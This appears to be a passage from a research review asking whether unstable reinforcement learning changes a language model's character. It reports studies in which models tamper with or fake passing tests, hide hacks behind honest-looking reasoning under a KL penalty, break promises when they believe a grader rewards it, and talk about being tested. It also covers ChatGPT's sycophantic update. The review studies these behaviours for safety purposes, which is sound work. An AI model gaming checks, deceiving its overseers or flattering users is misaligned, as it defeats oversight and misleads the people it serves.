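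None of this shows that unstable training was involved. One of Jose and Stastny's comparisons suggests that how the prompt framed the cheating mattered more. They used a technique called inoculation prompting, adding a line to the training prompt that said reward hacking was acceptable in this case. The models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to. If unstable updates had caused the misalignment, the added line should have made little difference, unless it also made training smoother. The study doesn't report gradients or entropy, which would help to check this.

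However, the documents that presented hacking as acceptable increased misalignment. Models trained on them scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment after learning to cheat, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without them. When the Institute tried six variants of the extra line on Olmo 7B, the highest rates of misalignment in "monitor disruption" and "frame colleague" also occurred with inoculation prompts, though the rates were low and the error bars wide.

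### Garbled text that counted as malice

The Institute's team first used Anthropic's judges, which are prompts for having one language model grade another. These had worked well for Claude but made systematic mistakes with open models. The judge for "monitor disruption" classified garbled text in the model's private reasoning as strategic planning. Other judges flagged empty or evasive answers, philosophical discussion of self-preservation, and sensible safety advice that mentioned firearms.

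Golechha and colleagues replaced all of them with a single strict judge, Claude Opus 4.6, which flags only clear malice, power-seeking, deliberate harm and similar behavior. They dropped one test because open models often answer that they have no goals, and another because most open models couldn't decode its cipher.

The original judge could therefore have made an unstable phase look like a surge of scheming. The new judge marks gibberish as aligned, so it can understate misalignment. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are misaligned and instability garbles half of all answers at random. About 5 misaligned answers remain readable, and the measured rate falls from 10% to about 5% even though the model's attitudes haven't changed. A coherence filter would also remove the garbled answers from the total, so the rate would stay at about 10%.

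### Runs that collapsed and relearned to cheat

In several of the Institute's long runs, the model learned to cheat, its reward collapsed to near zero, and with further training it learned to cheat again, more robustly than before. The clearest case was Olmo 32B on APPS, an easier set of coding problems. Golechha and colleagues call this pattern "double ascent". They don't know why it happens or whether it matters for alignment, and they asked readers for explanations.

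The collapse in the APPS run looks more like broken output than a return to honest work, if that run used the same reward scheme as the main experiments and the plotted reward is the total. That scheme gave 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for putting the reasoning inside the right tags. A model that only stopped cheating would have kept the 1 point, so a fall to near zero would mean the model had also stopped using the tags correctly.

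Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, describe a pattern that looks similar but has a known cause. They let two small models rewrite the tests for coding problems. For about ten steps, the models tried to cheat in many rollouts but failed, because the rewritten tests still contained checks that the models' code couldn't pass. The models then tried honest solutions for about 15 steps but rarely succeeded. After that, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time using print statements that always passed. This happened in both models with all five random seeds.

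The models returned to cheating because they rarely earned reward by solving problems honestly. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct rollouts counted in each update, the honest phase got shorter. On easier problems, one of the two models never went back to cheating. In double ascent, by contrast, the first round of cheating had succeeded, so failed hacks can't explain why the reward collapsed.

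An experiment by Beigi and colleagues may help explain why a model would relearn to cheat more robustly. Around step 180, when 40% of rollouts cheated, they switched to a reward that only correct solutions could earn. Cheating fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%. After 80 steps they restored the flawed reward, and cheating returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The model could still explain the loopholes throughout, and they consider this consistent with the fast return.

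A simpler explanation is that cheating restarted from a higher rate. It had fallen to 3%, which may still be well above its initial rate, and most of the time a behaviour takes to become common passes while it is rare. In the simple two-behaviour policy trained with ordinary gradients, starting from 3% instead of 0.4% would alone make the climb to 25% about 7.5 times faster. With GRPO's scaling and very large groups, the initial rate would have to be about 0.1% to give the same speedup. A model that comes out of a collapse still cheating in a few per cent of its rollouts would have the same head start.

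Random rewards may have a different effect from honest training. In another branch of the experiment, 70 steps of random rewards brought the model's ability to explain the loopholes back to roughly its original level. An unstable phase that scrambled the policy in this way could erase a bad habit, but if the loophole stayed open, training would still reward the habit afterwards.

A reader of the Institute's results compared double ascent to grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training data suddenly starts to generalise, and suggested that misalignment might become more likely at the second ascent. This is untested. The Institute's results include no misalignment scores from before and after a collapse, so double ascent shows only that a model's cheating can vanish and return. The idea would be easy to test if the team kept the checkpoints, because they would only need to run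 the "frame colleague" scenario at both peaks of cheating and count the unreadable answers in between.

### The KL penalty and hidden cheating

Golechha and colleagues noticed that a model trained with a KL penalty (β = 0.02) often reasoned as if it were solving the problem honestly, then submitted a hack. Without the penalty, the reasoning usually mentioned the hack, and the team saw more misalignment.

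The Institute (UK AISI) followed this up in June 2026 with what it calls a preliminary investigation. Olmo 32B gave the same result with three seeds. In one seed of Qwen-2.5-32B, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful (didn't match what the model then did) without the penalty, and nearly 100% was with it. Applying the penalty only to the final code roughly halved the problem, and a small deduction for unfaithful reasoning nearly eliminated it.

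The team's current explanation is that the hacks were easy enough for the model to carry out without thinking about them. Reasoning about a hack brought no extra reward, so the penalty pushed the reasoning back towards the original model's honest-looking style. A reader's test of one released checkpoint fits this explanation, since the model still cheated 20 times out of 20 with its reasoning removed.

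Models whose reasoning was faithful had about three times the misalignment rate of models whose reasoning was unfaithful. This held even for a model trained with both the KL penalty and the deduction, so the lower rate doesn't result only from staying close to the original model. A model that reasons openly about cheating may absorb more of the attitude behind it. Or the tests may miss misalignment in models that have learned not to write it down, which Golechha and colleagues list as a limitation of their first study.

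So a KL penalty that stabilises a run, besides holding the model's character in place, might also hide a change of values.

### Pervasive cheating with almost no wider change

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found the opposite of what Anthropic had reported. They trained Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese open model, and GPT-OSS 120B on a varied set of coding environments, with no hints, no synthetic documents and no KL penalty. Many of the hacks required attention to the specific task. But in an environment designed to rule out universal hacks, GPT-OSS found a nearly universal one, replacing the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

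Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. The habit carried over to some new tasks, including a chess environment where a model can cheat against a strong engine. It carried over best to coding tasks and tasks with an obvious scoring rule. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found similar transfer. After reinforcement learning on a number puzzle with a loophole, 38% of Qwen2.5-7B's solutions on an ordinary coding benchmark were exploit-like, up from 3% originally.

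The trained models showed little wider misalignment. They scored around 1% on the questions from Betley and colleagues, the automated auditor found no significant difference between the original and the trained GPT-OSS, and scores on Anthropic's six tests were close to zero. However, Kimi sometimes failed "monitor disruption", as it had before training.

Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke misalignment. Partway through training, they added a prompt that forbade cheating and described it as a clear sign of a broken, misaligned model. The reward and the cheating rate fell and then recovered. After about 50 steps, the model cheated slightly more on one benchmark and otherwise behaved as before. So a run's reward can fall and recover without a measurable change in values, although a new prompt caused this drop, not unstable training.

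### Why the results differ

| Study | Models | Source of the hacks | Variety of hacks | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Prompt or documents | Three | Inconsistent, mostly one test |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Prompt, in some runs also documents | Two | Clear rise |
| Beigi and colleagues | Mainly Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Own discovery | Three | Rose over training |
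| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B | Own discovery | Many | Almost none |

The choice of model probably explains part of the difference. GPT-OSS 120B barely changed in the Institute's prompted runs either, and its overall score fell significantly when the team combined prompts and documents. Yudelson and Ivanov doubt this explanation because ordinary fine-tuning on bad examples makes both of their models broadly misaligned. That result shows the models can become misaligned, but they may still resist it in reinforcement learning, where they train on their own output. Readers suggested that earlier safety training had separated cheating from malice in these models, or that models which already reason at length are less susceptible.

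Cheating can change how a model behaves elsewhere even if no documents or prompt taught it the concept of reward hacking. Beigi and colleagues' model had neither documents nor hints, and its misalignment still rose. Documents alone did raise misalignment in some models.

Researchers disagree about how the variety of hacks affects misalignment. Golechha and colleagues expected varied hacks to cause more of it, because a model can't memorise them and has to learn a general drive to exploit. Yudelson and Ivanov used varied hacks and found almost no misalignment. They suggest that a model with a few universal hacks may come to treat cheating as part of its identity, while a model with varied hacks learns them as a set of techniques. The four studies fit that pattern, but they also differ in model, prompts, judges and length of training. Yudelson and Ivanov concede that they formed this explanation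 partly after seeing the results, and that their training may have been too weak, particularly for Kimi.

Published results may overstate how often cheating leads to misalignment. A reader of the Kimi study knew of several failed, unpublished attempts to produce misalignment by teaching models to cheat. Some of these attempts were older than Anthropic's paper.

Instability could also be among the differences, but the published results can't be used to test this. Near the end of its run, GPT-OSS began to emit random tokens in a small fraction of rollouts. Yudelson and Ivanov discarded that part of the run and warn that the underlying problem, perhaps a bad training setting, may have affected earlier checkpoints in subtler ways. The model in which they found almost no misalignment therefore came from before the visible breakdown. If they still have checkpoints from the discarded part, running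 the same six tests on them could show whether the model's character changed as its output began to fail.

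## Changes in motives and persona during stable training

If models' motives also change during stable training, finding a changed model after an unstable run is only weak evidence that the instability changed it. The most detailed record of a change in motive comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested checkpoints from a part of that training that targeted only capabilities, before any safety training. They don't say whether the run was stable, so their results can't prove that stable training changes motives. But the checkpoints give some idea of whether the change was gradual or abrupt.

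### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model motivated to please its grader behaves the same as one motivated to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To distinguish the two motives, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed the model's beliefs about the grader.

The researchers generated thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, set in a fictional world. In one version of that world, OpenAI's automated grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer explicit loops. In the other, these preferences are reversed. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each version and gave both copies the same coding tasks. A model that serves its users should write loops in the first case and comprehensions in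 the second, and a reward-seeker should do the opposite.

The documents have to give two authorities opposing preferences because models carry beliefs about one authority over to another. In a trial with only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it wrote comprehensions. The documents also never describe how AI models behave, because the model could have imitated the behaviour described.

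Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but capable models tend to recognise such a prompt as a test. GPT-5.5 recognised it as one and submitted the code that users preferred.

The measure of reward-seeking is a gap in log-odds:

gap = (log-odds of a behaviour when the grader favours it and the other authority opposes it) − (log-odds when the two are swapped)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers trained 36 copies of each of four o3 checkpoints, one for each combination of three coding-style features, both directions and the six possible pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They then measured the style of each copy's code on 14 evaluations.

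To check the method, they applied it to three models they had trained, each to please one known authority. It identified the right authority in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

### Promises that depend on the grader

From o3's early to late checkpoints, the average gap grew for every pairing that included the grader but changed comparatively little for the other pairings. The model had therefore not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

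The researchers then tested honesty. The documents now described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demanded honesty, or the reverse. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
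|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Believing that the grader wanted completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. With around 300 answers per condition, the 95% margins of error on the two gaps are about 7 and 5 percentage points, so the increase is far larger than the sampling noise. Those margins don't include any variation between repeated fine-tunings on the same documents. A second scenario, in which the model faces penalties unless it falsifies regulatory reports, also produced a small gap early and a large one late.

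The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it learned anything from the documents. By contrast, the belief that the grader rewarded honesty cut the rate to 9%. The model's honesty therefore came to depend more on the grader between the two checkpoints. That is a change in motive, and an ordinary honesty test could miss it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account of the study, gives a simpler example. When a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones, the late checkpoint answered 4.

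Another possible explanation for the rise is that later checkpoints absorb the documents better. The flat results for the other pairings don't rule this out. If the early model already leaned slightly towards the grader and had no preference among the other authorities, better absorption would widen only the gaps that involve the grader. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations, including longer reasoning, and concluded that none adequately explained the rise.

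The results don't settle whether the change was gradual. The promise test compared only two checkpoints, so it can't show whether the change between them was gradual or abrupt. The coding results cover four checkpoints. The increase was nearly monotonic on two of the evaluations, but a single jump between the second and third checkpoints would also be monotonic. On two other evaluations, the evidence for any increase was mixed. Averaging across evaluations makes sharp jumps harder to detect, because jumps at different times would average out to a smooth rise.

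The same method showed a change of motive in models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, a safety research group, trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks until they tampered with the tests. On one feature of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in GPT-OSS and from 2 to 15 in Kimi. Yudelson and Ivanov trained cheating versions of the same two base models and found almost no wider misalignment. If the two pairs of trained models are alike, both pairs became more reward-seeking in a way that the usual misalignment tests don't measure.

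### No effect in Olmo 3

On 4 December 2026, vigji published an attempt to replicate the o3 result during ARENA, a training course in AI safety. The attempt used Olmo 3, which was suitable because its developers released checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did not make the model more reward-seeking.

This conflicts with the o3 result only if the test could have detected an effect. A small replication could rule out an increase as large as the 62 points in o3's promise test and still miss one of 13 points, like Kimi's. With 50 answers in each of the four conditions, the margin of error on a 62-point increase would be about 22 points. An 80% chance of detecting a 13-point increase when rates are near 50% would require about 460 answers per condition.

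The documents and training settings also matter. Højmark and colleagues had to revise them many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the setup is poor. vigji trained adapters, whereas the o3 experiments updated all the weights. That difference probably isn't decisive, since adapters were enough to reveal the effect in GPT-OSS.

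Or the two models may really differ. The o3 checkpoints came from a production run at a leading company and had no safety training, while Olmo's developers had tuned it on preference data before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's training tasks may also have been more varied, which could have favored tracking the grader's preferences, a strategy that Højmark and colleagues argue scores well in many environments. Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies such training pressures, could help test whether these differed between the two runs. Højmark and colleagues stress that their trend comes from one run of one model family.

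Neither experiment can connect reward-seeking to instability. Comparing Olmo before and after reinforcement learning leaves out what happened during training. If someone finds the effect in another open model, testing intermediate checkpoints and publishing the results with the gradient and entropy curves would show whether reward-seeking changes when training becomes unstable.

### Reasoning about being tested

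o3 also began to write more about tests and graders in its reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, tracked this through the same capabilities training. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training included no alignment tasks. On capability tests that share stayed at zero. A broader habit, which they call metagaming, increased on both. It covers any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the scenario.

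The evidence for a gradual change is better here. In the scenario about falsified reports, the share of responses that contained metagaming rose steadily while reasoning length stayed roughly constant, so the model wasn't mentioning graders more often just because it wrote more. Later OpenAI runs also showed an increase. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't say whether any of these runs was stable, but a steady rise that recurs in several runs is hard to attribute to one unstable episode.

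The change also looks more like a new habit than a new skill, because the model didn't get significantly better at distinguishing transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use when asked directly.

The model's actions changed much less than its reasoning. In a survey that tests for power-seeking, it reasoned increasingly about oversight and reward, but its rate of misaligned actions rose and fell without a significant net change. Comparing only two checkpoints could therefore have shown a rise or a fall. Schoen and Nitishinskaya never found the model taking on a misaligned persona, and it gave no misaligned answers on a set of questions that included Betley and colleagues'. Successful reward hacking also stayed very rare during this part of training, whereas in the experiments on flawed coding tests, misalignment rose only once models had learned to cheat. So a model's reasoning about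 graders can change a lot without the model cheating or changing its persona.

Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to motive, however. On evaluations that Højmark and colleagues designed to invite reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints both wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, even though their honesty depended on the grader to very different degrees.

Terms such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", which were rare at first, also became more common and increasingly referred to whatever was grading the model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these terms only through extensive manual review, so searching for a fixed list of words would probably have underestimated the increase.

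### Larger changes between training stages

Some of the largest changes in o3 came after the capabilities run. Between the last checkpoint of that run and the released model, metagaming in the scenario about falsified reports fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model became honest for good reasons or learned not to write its metagaming down. In a test of whether the model deliberately underperforms, metagaming instead rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

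Olmo 3 shows a similar pattern, and the evidence is more specific about which training stage was responsible. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, the model mentions being tested in about 1% of responses during pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning raises that share substantially. DPO (direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers) sharply lowers it, and reinforcement learning raises it again. The share roughly doubled between two released 32B versions whose only difference is that the later one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning on the same data.

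This fits with vigji's null result, because mentioning an evaluation and caring about the score are separate traits. Olmo could mention evaluations more often while still siding with users.

A trend in a model's values can also reverse when the training stage changes. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that safety-related values in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct increased during supervised fine-tuning and decreased during DPO. They could partly predict the changes during DPO without training the model. For each pair of answers in the dataset, they measured the difference in the model's activations and how closely it matched the activation direction for each value. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.74.

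A prediction made this way doesn't use gradient spikes, entropy or the learning rate, yet it works fairly well. This suggests that the content of the data determined most of the ordering of the changes, which supports the hypothesis that a third factor, rather than instability, causes them. However, DPO doesn't train the model on its own output in a loop, so the result might not hold for reinforcement learning. Researchers could try the same method on rollouts, weighting them by their advantages. If it predicted the values of healthy checkpoints well but failed across an unstable phase, the instability would have affected the model's values in a way that the data doesn't explain.

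### Small changes inside the model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for changes in a model's internal activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into a long list of features, many of which correspond to something a person can recognise. With a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, feature 500 at step 0 would have no relation to feature 500 at step 600, so they trained a single autoencoder on activations from all the checkpoints. They measured each feature's drift as its average activation at the end of training minus its average at the start.

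In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with GRPO and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps up to step 600. Most of the change was in about ten features. Training strengthened features for arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the symbols that mark off equations, and it weakened some that respond to the people, objects and units in a problem. When they added the strengthened features to the original model, it put its answer in the required format 60% of the time, up from 9%, compared with 53% for the model after reinforcement learning.

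They describe the drift as small and gradual. "Gradual" is doubtful, because about 86% of the strengthening took place in the first 50 steps, between the first two checkpoints. With no checkpoint in between, the strengthening could have been steady or concentrated in five steps. After those 50 steps, the set of active features did change smoothly.

"Small" is also hard to interpret. The largest drift near the output is 0.060 in one analysis, but individual features drift by up to 0.81 in another, apparently in the same layer. Du and colleagues don't say whether training was stable, though nothing in their description of the main run suggests a breakdown.

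For values, the more important limitation is that the activations came from maths prompts, which are unlikely to elicit an attitude from a model. The dictionary also failed to account for about half of the variance in the activations, and a change in persona could lie in that half. The study is good evidence that short training on maths mostly teaches a small model to present its answers properly, but weak evidence that such training leaves the model's character unchanged.

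### Why smooth internal change can produce a sudden switch

Even if a model's weights moved in a straight line at constant speed, its behaviour could still jump, because behaviour is not a linear function of the weights. The clearest case is a model that always outputs its most likely token. Suppose the log-odds of a dishonest continuation over an honest one rise from −0.1 to 0.1. A model that samples its tokens would then be dishonest 52.5% of the time instead of 47.5%, while a model that always outputs the most likely token would switch from always being honest to always being dishonest.

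The experiment in which Du and colleagues added features to the original model shows the same thing in a real network. They increased the strength in equal steps:

| Strength of the added features | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the required format | 9% | 32% | 60% | 47% | 3% |
| Correct answers, in any format | 28% | 25% | 33% | 20% | 1% |

The internal change between 15 and 20 was no larger than any of the others, but it almost completely destroyed the model's ability to answer. Behaviour can therefore change abruptly even when internal drift is smooth, although this was an artificial intervention, not training, and doesn't show that a real run would cross such a threshold.

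### Less variety and a narrower persona

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers less varied, which can look like a change of persona. Suppose a model recommends renting over buying in 70% of its answers, and training raises this to 98%. Policy entropy over that choice falls from 0.61 to 0.10 nats, and nearly every user now gets the same advice, but the model's most common recommendation has not changed. A change of attitude would be a switch to recommending buying, which could happen with no loss of entropy.

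Du and colleagues found this kind of sharpening in mathematics. They took 29 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token but got right after reinforcement learning. The original model solved every one of them at least once in 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt, so training had made an existing behaviour more common. The experiment tested only mathematics, but if the same holds for manners and opinions, stable training would tend to exaggerate a persona the model already has, which is less alarming than giving it a new one.

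Another of their runs shows that a model's behaviour can narrow on the training tasks without narrowing elsewhere. On the training problems, the average response shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because the model had learned to give only the answer in the right format. The same checkpoints still wrote solutions of normal length on two other sets of maths problems, so the model had not collapsed or become curt in general. A claim that a model's persona has narrowed therefore needs evidence from prompts unlike the training tasks, such as requests for personal advice.

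Researchers also need to measure policy entropy and attitudes at the same checkpoints. Du and colleagues tracked features, accuracy and format but not entropy, while Aphale and Liu tracked entropy and correct code but didn't test attitudes. An experimenter could measure both with little extra effort by asking each checkpoint the same open-ended questions many times and recording the most common answer and the spread of answers. If the spread shrank while the most common answer stayed the same, the model would have lost variety but kept its persona.

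## What two failures in ChatGPT show

In April 2025, ChatGPT became so flattering within two days that OpenAI withdrew the update responsible. A year later, the company explained why its models kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI attributed both changes largely to the rewards it had used in training, and neither explanation involves an unstable training run.

### The flattering update

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers prepared each update by testing many post-training adjustments separately and then combining them into one model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting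 sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published three days earlier, OpenAI had said more simply that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

Results from the tests before release were mostly good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model and compare their reactions with those of other users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that a candidate known as HH stood out in these tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

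Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to the model's over-the-top validation and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later called the release the wrong decision.

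The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints followed at once. One user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### A sudden release and a sudden change in training

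Users saw a sudden change because OpenAI replaced one finished model with another. They would have seen the same jump even if sycophancy had grown gradually during training. Someone would have to test intermediate checkpoints from the run that produced HH to find out whether it grew suddenly, and OpenAI has published no such tests.

The engineers built many candidates with slightly different recipes, so the March and April models may have come from separate training runs rather than a single one. In that case, the models differ much as two runs with different KL penalties would, and there was no training step at which one character turned into the other.

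OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the failure in combination. The formula for the KL-regularised optimum shows how this could happen. Suppose the reference model agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time, agreeing earns 0.14 less reward than correcting, and β is 0.05. Three separate changes each raise the reward for agreeing by 0.06, for a total increase of 0.18.

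| Changes adopted | None | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for agreeing minus reward for correcting | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| Share of false beliefs the model agrees with | 1.5% | 4.8% | 14% | 36% |

Engineers who tested each change alone would see a rise of about three points, which they could easily miss without a test for sycophancy. The model that combines the changes agrees with more than a third of false beliefs, even though the optimiser worked correctly in every case.

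Choosing between candidates could have added to the problem. Suppose five candidates differ in sycophancy by chance, and the correlation between their sycophancy and their popularity is 0.5. On average, the most popular one will then be about 0.6 standard deviations more sycophantic than a typical candidate. This selection involves no weight updates, as in the best-of-N experiment by Shapira and colleagues.

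Sycophancy had also been increasing before HH. VentureBeat (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that the "last couple of" updates had made the model's personality too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG, the late-March version that OpenAI went back to. OpenAI did not go back further because GG was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. If two successive rounds of training both increased sycophancy, the cause is more likely to be a lasting feature of the rewards than an accident in one run.

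### Causes outside the weights

Some of the flattery may have come from the system prompt rather than from training. VentureBeat also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects on behaviour. OpenAI's longer account mentions the system prompt only as part of the fix.

OpenAI adds that memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) later tested something similar at Meta, giving 14 models 3,298 messages written to invite undue agreement, such as support for a false claim. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on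 average, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

The users were synthetic, so these figures don't estimate how much memory affected real conversations. But they show that a product can become more sycophantic while the model's weights stay the same. Attributing a change to training therefore requires comparing checkpoints with the same system prompt and the same memory, or no memory.

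### A controlled test of flattering rewards

The Meta researchers also ran the kind of comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack. They trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for 1,000 steps with GRPO, using another language model as the judge. For each of 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony, they trained one copy with a grading rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that favoured its opposite. Claude Opus wrote the rubrics. Its instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but its rubric for supportiveness still rewarded answers that validated the user's views.

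| Training step | 10 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points | 0.34 | 1.07 | 1.66 | 2.95 |

After step 10, the gap grew by between 0.24 and 0.30 points per 100 steps in every interval. An average over 20 pairs could hide jumps at different times in different runs. However, the largest gap for any value at the end was only 6 points, so nothing suggests a switch as large as the one in the search agents that stopped searching altogether.

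The effect is also much smaller than users' descriptions of GPT-4o suggest. At step 1,000, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for their counterparts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately picked values likely to make the judge favour sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment supports a steady mechanism but can't account for the size of the change in ChatGPT.

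Their study of human preferences helps explain why the thumbs data could have been risky. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of answers, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28% of comparisons and less agreeable in 20%. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin in favour of agreement rose from about 9 points to 23. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values, the margin on such claims was 2 points against agreement. ChatGPT users who press a thumbs-up button are probably closer to the Arena voters than to the Community Alignment annotators.

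### How the goblins spread

The second failure was trivial for users, but OpenAI documented its development in training much better. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger still with GPT-5.4. By then, "Nerdy", a personality users could choose for ChatGPT, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

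Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, which explains some of this. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare rollouts that mentioned goblins or gremlins with rollouts on the same task that didn't. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the rollouts that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

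OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the mentions it tracked during training rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. As an illustration, a rise from 1% to 5% with the prompt would go with a rise from 0.01% to 0.05% without it. When a behaviour is rare, equal proportional growth means an equal shift in log-odds, which is roughly what one would expect if training strengthened a shared habit and the prompt only made it more likely to appear.

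The spread was less even in the released product. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881% with Nerdy, 737% with Quirky and 265% with Friendly, and fell with Efficient and Professional, according to figures from OpenAI's chart in PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*. Successive releases differ in much more than one reward, so the difference doesn't contradict the measurements made during training.

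Model outputs also reinforced the habit, because OpenAI reused model-generated rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The examples for GPT-5.5 included many with goblins and gremlins. That model never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had started training it before anyone found the cause. The company has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

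Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how such a habit spreads beyond one persona. They fine-tuned a model to mention goblins under persona prompts, and it did so in 64% of answers under those prompts but only 0.4% under others. If the model had first learned the habit without a system prompt, the rates after the same persona training were 73% under the persona prompts and 68% under others. The first stage alone had produced 46% under the other prompts, so the persona training added about 22 points under prompts it had never used. By analogy, once reused rollouts had made mentioning goblins part of ChatGPT's default behavior, any further reward for it under one personality could have strengthened the habit everywhere.

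That experiment used supervised fine-tuning. When Zhao and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning on coding problems with a loophole, the habit spread without a first stage. A model trained under a programmer prompt cheated in 50% of answers under that prompt and in 54% under a prompt that told it not to cheat.

OpenAI contrasts the goblins with bugs that show up as a collapsing test score or "a spiking training metric", which engineers can trace to one change. The goblins appeared gradually over several model generations, and quick checks could miss them. In *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a tester tried to elicit them by asking short questions ten times each. GPT-5.5 never mentioned a goblin when asked for a creature beginning with G. The tester took such results as evidence against a cause in reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's investigation soon found one. Ten answers without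 a goblin are weak evidence, because they rule out only rates above about 26% for that question.

### Which failures become public

Neither case is good evidence that instability leaves a model's character unchanged. Companies tend to explain failures that users have noticed. If the loss spikes or the reward collapses, engineers may go back to an earlier checkpoint, so a model changed by the episode would never reach the public. Both failures reached users because the usual monitoring had not flagged them. Published accounts might therefore rarely mention changes caused by unstable phases, even if such changes were common.

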